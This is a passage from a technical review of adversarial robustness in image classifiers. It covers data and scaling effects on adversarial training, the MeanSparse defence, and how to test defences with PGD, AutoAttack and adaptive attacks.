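They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, where ε is the perturbation limit and d is the number of input values, any algorithm's expected robust accuracy is close to 50%, the same as always giving one answer. For a fixed ε, multiplying d by 100 multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 10, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

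The lower limit on training data applies to every kind of model, so a better architecture or optimiser cannot get around it. It holds even for an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier, because the proof uses only one perturbation per class. Enough data does make a classifier both accurate and robust in this setting, unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where no amount of data is enough.

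The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model problem, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first replaces each value with its sign needs very few, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a sign. MNIST is close to this case, and the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had learned to threshold their inputs in a similar way. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding step into MNIST networks, they needed far less training data to make the networks robust.

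Photographs are much more complicated than either model problem, so the theorems cannot predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Experiments with smaller training sets are still consistent with the theorems. As the SVHN training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that PGD training for too long can reduce robust accuracy on test images. Robust accuracy on both training and test images rises at first, then jumps when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) drops. After that, training accuracy keeps rising, while test accuracy soon starts to fall and continues falling for the rest of training. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this robust overfitting affects multi-step training and develops over many epochs.

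The simplest remedy is early stopping: attacking the network on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that do best. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping could match the gains then reported for TRADES and MART, and their network reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues later found that TRADES still led PGD training by about one percentage point when both used early stopping.

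Gowal and colleagues also varied the length of training, using early stopping throughout. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an epoch counted as 50,000 images.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | – |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | – | 56.98% |

The best training length doubled from 200 to 400 epochs when the network had more training images, as expected if a shortage of data causes overfitting. Early stopping did not fully protect networks that trained for too long.

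Other training details also affect robust accuracy. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it fell by 5 points. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in two sharp steps reduced it by about 3 points. RandAugment, which distorts training images at random and often helps ordinary networks, reduced it by more than 3 points. These differences are larger than many of the gains that papers report for new defences.

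### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues with the ordinary weights θ, but testing uses their moving average, θ′. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. When training only on CIFAR-10 images, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31% with a τ of 0.9975. With extra images, the best τ was 0.995, which raised it from 58.41% to 59.14%, while a τ of 0.999 lowered it to 57.16%.

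Weight averaging also makes the timing of early stopping less important. The ordinary weights are most robust only briefly, shortly after the second learning rate drop, and a check between epochs can miss that peak. The averaged weights stayed near their peak robustness for about 25 epochs.

Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial weight perturbation as a different remedy in 2020. Each training step perturbs both the weights and the images to raise the loss, then uses the perturbed versions to compute the update. Training therefore favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss. The method reached 56.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Gowal and colleagues suspected that weight averaging has a similar effect, since it also tends to find flat regions of the loss. If so, combining the two methods would improve robustness by less than the sum of their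 separate gains.

### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues argued from the start that robustness needs larger networks, because a boundary that lies some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that merely separates the images. They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny convolutional network. The smallest versions learned to classify digits with ordinary training but gave every image the same class when trained on PGD examples.

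The min-max objective explains this collapse. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that is accurate on clean images but not robust can have a much higher loss under attack. If a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, its lowest loss under attack may come from giving the same output for every image.

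On CIFAR-10, where both networks were large enough to learn, network size had a milder effect. Making the network ten times wider raised accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width separately. A name such as WRN-28-10 means a wide residual network with 28 layers that is 10 times as wide as a standard one. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted attacks.

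| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| WRN-46-15 | 86.73% / 52.74% | 91.78% / 60.56% |
| WRN-28-20 | 86.87% / 51.78% | 91.63% / 59.90% |
| WRN-34-20 | 87.32% / 52.91% | 92.14% / 60.90% |
| WRN-46-20 | 87.22% / 53.24% | 92.08% / 61.14% |

Larger networks were generally more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but robust accuracy varied by less than 3 points across the whole range of sizes. The extra images raised it by about 8 points at every size. Depth was a better use of computation than width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 had higher robust accuracy, by 0.96 points without the extra images and 0.66 points with them.

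### Unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and labelling more by hand is slow. In 2019 several groups, including Uesato and colleagues, added unlabelled images instead. Yair Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 from *80 Million Tiny Images*, a large collection of small web pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 predicted their labels, and adversarial training then used these predictions as if they were correct. The resulting network reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. A year later, the best published result without extra data was 53.74%.

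Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection to see how many extra images to use. They removed copies of CIFAR-10 test images, scored the remaining images with a classifier, and kept an equal number of the highest-scoring ones for each class. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Larger selections include images that fit the ten classes less well. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar limit, though in their experiments 500,000 images were already too many.

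The share of extra images in each batch also affects robust accuracy. If half of every batch comes from CIFAR-10, each CIFAR-10 image appears ten times as often as each of the 500,000 extra images. With Carmon's images, raising the extra share from 50% to 70% increased robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.36%, while lowering it to 10% reduced accuracy to 51.79%. With the set of a million images, raising the share to 70% added 1.32 points, which is more than the gap by which that set had trailed the smaller one. The apparent harm from adding the last half million images may therefore have come partly from giving the extra images too little weight.

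Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging, the smooth activation function SiLU and a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters. The network reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88% with them. A WRN-28-10, the size Carmon and colleagues had used, reached 62.80% with the same training method and extra images. About half of the 6.35-point improvement on the 2019 result therefore came from better training and the rest from the larger network.

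### Generated images

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images in many small steps, removed the need to search the web for suitable pictures. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can generate as many new images of each class as a developer wants. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used such images to reach 70.69% robust accuracy, and by then training sets contained up to 50 million generated images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.71%. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

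| Year | Extra images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 web pictures | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Web pictures | WRN-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.88% |
| 2023 | Generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.71% |

The 2020 and 2023 networks have the same depth and width, so size cannot explain the 5-point difference between them. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy throughout, which supports the view that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off between the two accuracies.

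Generated images narrowed the gap in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images, but did not close it. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's component attacks against the 2023 network. The network correctly classified 94.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images and 73.5% of attacked test images. This 21-point gap is less than half the one Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018.

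### A scaling law for robustness

Language-model scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted similar formulas to adversarial training, adding a term for the quality of the generated images. They measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly.

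Their main formula is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality. Quality enters through B′ and E′, which one can write as

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^q

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^p

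With perfect images, both factors equal 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law. The loss L is the TRADES loss under 40-step PGD, so it combines clean and robust performance.

To fit the constants, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on five amounts of data from their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65. They then used three lower-quality generators to estimate p and q. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators not used in the fit. Its predictions were poor for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, so they built a more complicated formula that also covered them. The two formulas led to similar conclusions.

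The estimated limit E′ is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images, which implies that p is about 0.15. Better generators would therefore help, but most of the remaining loss would persist even with perfect images.

The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model, partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image and partly because every training step includes a 10-step attack. With good images, the best network size grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52, so 100 times more computation should go into a network about 9 times larger and a dataset about 11 times larger. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, which would mean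 a network 29 times larger and only 3.5 times more data.

By this measure, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a point better, and needed less than a third of the computation to classify an image. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so real photographs are not essential once a good generator exists. Their record of 73.71% took 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹ operations.

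These results show that the formula works well near the settings used to fit it, but its most quoted predictions are for settings far outside that range. With perfect images and unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. Matching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

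The largest training run used to fit the curve involved 316 million parameters, 100 million images and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The prediction for human-level performance extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents would change the answer enormously. It also assumes images of a quality that no generator had reached. The fitted constants apply to one family of networks and one training method, and a better architecture or a more efficient algorithm would follow a different curve. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is impractical, but weak evidence about what other methods could achieve.

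### Do attacked images still match their labels?

A ceiling of 90% would make sense if some attacks changed what the image actually shows. AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to classify these attacked images and mark each answer as high or low confidence. The people then classified the same images without the perturbations.

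On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, compared with 44% for GPT-4. To estimate accuracy on the full test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the people would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the raters. In the rest, the raters saw no clear object of the right class.

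This evidence shows that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what people see, contrary to the usual assumption behind the benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54 brightness steps apart, but this is consistent with the evidence because they compared only images in the dataset. An attack can move a blurry picture of a horse to a nearby point outside the dataset that looks like something else.

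The 10% figure is much less certain. All three people were members of the research team, and they did not check the 7,371 images that they were assumed to get right. They also made roughly 300 to 400 errors on the clean versions, where their accuracy was about 25% higher. Those errors account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error, so the attack caused only about 6 points. The 7.3% of images classed as invalid is probably a better estimate of how many images no longer matched their labels.

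The study also did not measure how robust people are, because it used AutoAttack perturbations optimised to fool one particular network. An attacker who could optimise them against people might do more damage. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which images made to fool robust networks misled people more than images made to fool ordinary networks did. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as networks improve, so a figure from one network in 2024 cannot serve as a fixed limit for CIFAR-10. The match between 90.46% and the scaling law's ceiling could easily be a coincidence, since both numbers have wide margins of error.

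Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network also misclassified 1,902 images that still recognisably matched their labels. Invalid images therefore account for about a quarter of its errors, and they do not explain most of the gap between its accuracy and that of people.

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend leaving invalid images out of the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the true label. They also found preliminary signs that attacks during training produce invalid images. If so, PGD training sometimes teaches a network to give the wrong answer.

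### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues raised the record without training a new network. MeanSparse modifies a finished adversarially trained network by inserting a simple operation before each activation function. If z is a value inside the network, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training set, the operation returns

μ if |z − μ| ≤ α · σ, and z otherwise.

For example, with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. An attack that moves a value from 0.15 to 0.28 then has no effect on the rest of the network.

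The idea is that values close to the mean carry little information about the image because they are common, but an attacker can add up many small changes to them. Erasing those changes should hinder the attacker more than the classifier. The weights stay fixed, and measuring the means and standard deviations took less than two minutes on CIFAR-10. The only parameter to choose is α, which is the same throughout the network. On one leading network, raising α from 0 to 0.25 increased accuracy under a PGD-type attack from 73.87% to 74.74% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. At α = 0.5, both accuracies were lower than at α = 0.

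MeanSparse raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. It cannot replace adversarial training, since it raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network at 8/255 only from 0% to 0.01%.

Some of the measured gain from MeanSparse could come from making the attack less effective without making the network more robust. The operation's output is constant for values near the mean, so the gradient there is zero and a PGD attacker gets no gradient information through those values. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients.

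They ran two checks on an adversarially trained 18-layer network. One used Square Attack, which needs no gradients because it searches by trying random changes. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α = 0.2, so the gain isn't confined to gradient attacks. The other was an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. It maximised

L(x + δ, y) − λ · Σ ‖m ⊙ (z − z^δ)‖

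where z and z^δ are the values entering a MeanSparse operation for the clean and perturbed images, and m selects the values that the operation would replace on the clean image. The sum covers all the operations in the network. The penalty steers the attacker away from changes that MeanSparse would erase. The table compares it with ordinary 50-step PGD.

| α | Clean | PGD-50 | Strongest adaptive attack |
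|---|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

The adaptive attack recovered only about 0.3 points, so most of the gain survived. But the attack changes what the attacker aims for without restoring the missing gradients. A more direct test would keep MeanSparse when computing the prediction and ignore it when computing the gradient, so that the attacker receives a signal through every value. Wang uses this type of technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, against the hybrid classifier described earlier. Another test would compute adversarial examples on the original network, which has the same weights, and try them on the modified one. The adaptive attack of Amini and colleagues does neither, and they tested it on the small network, not on the record holders. Until someone runs such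 tests on the large networks, 73.71% is the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved on CIFAR-10.

### The best current scores

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed MeanSparse networks at the top of all four RobustBench rankings it covers. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack, along with the accuracy of the same networks without MeanSparse.

| Benchmark and budget | Clean | Robust | Robust before MeanSparse |
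|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.78% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

The newest network in those rankings dates from 2024, so they have shown no progress for about two years. Wang reported a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. Adding the hybrid classifier to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

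Wang's scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's because they come from only 2,500 test images, a quarter of the set, and from attacks of 40 steps instead of 100. Wang estimates that these shortcuts raise scores by about half a point. Correcting for that would put the hybrid at around 76%, slightly above MeanSparse, but the margin of error with so few images is larger than the difference. The score also depends heavily on how well Wang's substitute networks imitate the hybrid.

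On ImageNet, Wang's best result was 60.6%, below the leaderboard record of 62.12%, which is held by a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Robust accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 despite the larger number of classes, but the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large. Extra data has played little part in the ImageNet results, since 29 of the 30 ranked networks used none. Architecture has mattered more. Under one of AutoAttack's component attacks, Amini and colleagues measured 60.3% for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and 52.2% for a modified wide residual network.

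## Testing the defence with stronger attacks

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack method can work, since an attacker needs only one that does.

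They also argue that making attacks slower does not make a network more robust, even if fooling it takes ten seconds per image instead of one. A fair test therefore gives the attacker plenty of computation, and its result depends heavily on how the attacker uses it.

### The settings of a PGD attack

Gowal and colleagues went through the choices one by one in the 2019 study that introduced MultiTargeted.

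Adding steps or restarts can't weaken an attack that keeps the best result it has found. But Croce and Hein (2020) report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss usually levels off after a few steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning every other setting with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

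**Step size.** Long steps let the attack explore more of the allowed set, while short steps let it get closer to a nearby maximum of the loss, so a fixed step size is a compromise. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with steps of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and divide the size by ten halfway through the attack and again at three quarters. With a budget of 8/255, the first steps can move a pixel across its whole allowed range, which is 0.063 wide.

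The **optimiser** is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The usual PGD rule keeps only the gradient's sign. Adam, which is better known for training networks, uses running averages of past gradients, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing direction moves less. Gowal and colleagues found that Adam was the most consistent choice and the least sensitive to step size, although sign steps did better on some networks whose activations saturate.

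**Loss.** PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, but it can also maximise the margin loss, which is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Cross-entropy can fail if a network scales up its logits. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, its gradient with respect to the correct logit has a size of 0.33, which is one minus the probability of the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the gradient to about 0.00005. PGD can still use this gradient because it needs only the sign. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 makes the gradient too small for a computer to represent, so it becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

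Croce and Hein found a released CIFAR-10 network whose input gradient was zero in nearly every entry. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 40.22%.

The choice of loss often matters more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the strongest fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered both figures by about one percentage point. The most common setup, which takes gradient-sign steps of about ε/10 on cross-entropy, was never the best option on any dataset or network Gowal and colleagues tested.

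### Re-attacks on public networks

Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES team released their networks and invited others to attack them. The table shows Gowal and colleagues' results, starting from the figures on the public leaderboards. Their PGD attack used 1,000 steps, with 180 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on MNIST, and their MultiTargeted attack used the same amount of computation.

| Network | Leaderboard figure | PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
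|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 89.62% | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.53% | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

The leaderboard figure for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network came from an attack with 10 restarts of 20 steps each, or 200 steps per image. The longer PGD attack used 180,000 steps per image, 900 times as many, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Changing the attack's loss function lowered it by about another half a point.

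TRADES lost more, about 3.5 points, mainly because the original test was badly tuned. That test took 1,000 steps using the sign of the gradient. When Gowal and colleagues split the same number of steps into 20 runs of 50 and tuned the other settings, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 54.05%.

Gowal and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy in their 2020 study of training methods. A 70-layer network trained with MART and extra images scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under their strongest set of attacks. They concluded that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking, which weak attacks fail to overcome.

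The loss used in the training attack can have a similar effect. With extra images, a network trained against cross-entropy attacks and one trained against margin attacks looked equally robust under 40-step PGD, at 61.46% and 61.53%. Under the stronger attacks, the cross-entropy network scored 58.41% and the margin network 55.18%. The margin loss is therefore risky for training, though it is a good choice for testing.

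Weak tests still make new methods look better than they are. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* proposes A3, a small module that rescales a network's activations. The table compares an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with and without A3. Both versions were trained on PGD examples.

| Attack | PGD training | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.5 |
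| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.5 |
| Logit-gap attack, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.1 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.0 |

Running PGD for five times as many steps doesn't reduce the gain, but changing the loss cuts it by more than half. Most of the improvement under PGD therefore appears to be specific to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss. The plain network loses less than 5 points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, while the network with A3 loses more than 11.

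### Defences that hid their gradients

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

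Some of these defences included an operation with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing predictions but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0%.

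The designers of thermometer encoding had also combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack on the encoded values, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without any encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

Other defences relied on randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random version is unreliable for another, so Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many versions. This lowered the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

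PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each image through a long series of small corrections, over which gradients tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradients as if the cleaning left the image unchanged, and their attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network made it no more robust than PGD training alone.

Only two of the nine defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. One had claimed only about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The other, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at 0.031, about 8/255. One likely reason is that PGD training changes only the network's weights, so an attacker can compute gradients in the ordinary way.

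### Signs of false robustness

The first five rows below are patterns that, according to Athalye and colleagues, suggest masked gradients. The last two rows follow from the failures described above and from adversarial logit pairing.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones | Many small steps allow the attacker to correct course, so the longer attack has probably got stuck |
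| Transfer or query-only attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has all the information the others have, and more |
| Accuracy stays above 0% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
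| A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy | The larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets longer | The attack had not finished when the shorter test stopped |
| Accuracy is much lower when the attack uses logits instead of cross-entropy | The network may have made the gradient of cross-entropy useless or misleading |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own tests. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

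A defence can pass all these checks and still fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and notes that the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues doesn't meet all of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the original five signs as proof that gradients were sound. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs miss some cases of obfuscation.

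A network can also show a mild warning sign and still have some robustness. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein's gradient attacks left 90.57% accuracy, and an attack without gradients left 88.56%. The network's thresholds hide some gradients, as described earlier, but in this test the attack that didn't use gradients lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points more.

### How AutoAttack works

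Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune an attack for each new defence. Its two main features are an automatic step-size rule and a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

The rule belongs to APGD, their version of PGD. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and reviews progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

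1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. Each step also includes some momentum from the previous one. In the earlier example of a pixel whose loss peaked at +4, PGD moved back and forth between +3 and +5. None of those moves raised the loss, so APGD would have halved the step size and got closer to the peak.

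The loss is the logit ratio mentioned earlier:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the ratio is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 for logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0, so scaling the logits can't defeat the attack. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attacker would have nothing to maximise.

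AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

- **APGD on cross-entropy** is non-targeted and uses one start. It is the strongest of the four against most randomised defences.
- **Targeted APGD on the logit ratio** aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn. It usually does best on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine targets. It uses the gradients of the logits, and it can succeed on some networks with masked gradients.
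- **Square Attack** is the gradient-free random search described earlier, limited here to 5,000 queries. It did best on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth.

The next table shows why testing a defence with one attack is not enough. The first and last networks are from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are from defences that Croce and Hein re-tested.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
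|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

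Testing with only the cross-entropy attack would make the second network look almost perfectly robust, although the targeted attack fools it on every image. FAB fails completely on the fourth network, where Square Attack does best. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, and the gradient-free attack is weaker, as expected if the gradients are useful.

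Accuracy against the combined attacks is lower than against any single one because the attacks fool different images. If two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, and only 20 of those images fall to both, accuracy is 60% against each attack alone but 40% against the two together.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of the 49 networks without random components. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it using 200-step PGD with 180 restarts. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

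PGD training held up much better than most of the alternatives reported to beat it. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell 3 points from the published 47.04%, while one rival's fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and another's from 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences were variations or refinements of PGD training.

Separately developed attacks now reduce adversarially trained networks to almost the same accuracy. On the released CIFAR-10 networks from the PGD and TRADES papers, accuracies under MultiTargeted and AutoAttack differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues combined APGD and MultiTargeted into a different suite, which left two other adversarially trained networks with accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack. These small differences suggest that attacks have little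 room left to improve, although the attacks share many ideas and could miss the same adversarial examples.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is tailored to a finished defence, for example by replacing thermometer encoding with a smooth ramp. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can't be tailored in this way, because its authors chose its methods before they saw the defence.

Many researchers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences that their designers had already tested this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein likewise recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

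*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of robustness testing, cites a general-purpose attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The attack targets networks on which one part of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a bad direction. Talluri also cites work in which TRADES masked gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so a training method's good record doesn't guarantee that every network trained with it is robust.

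Attacks on ordinary PGD training need less adaptation than attacks on most defences, because the trained model is a standard network with usable gradients. Attacks on methods that add a component, such as MeanSparse or A3, need more. The tests suggested earlier for MeanSparse would also suit A3.

### Following the attack step by step

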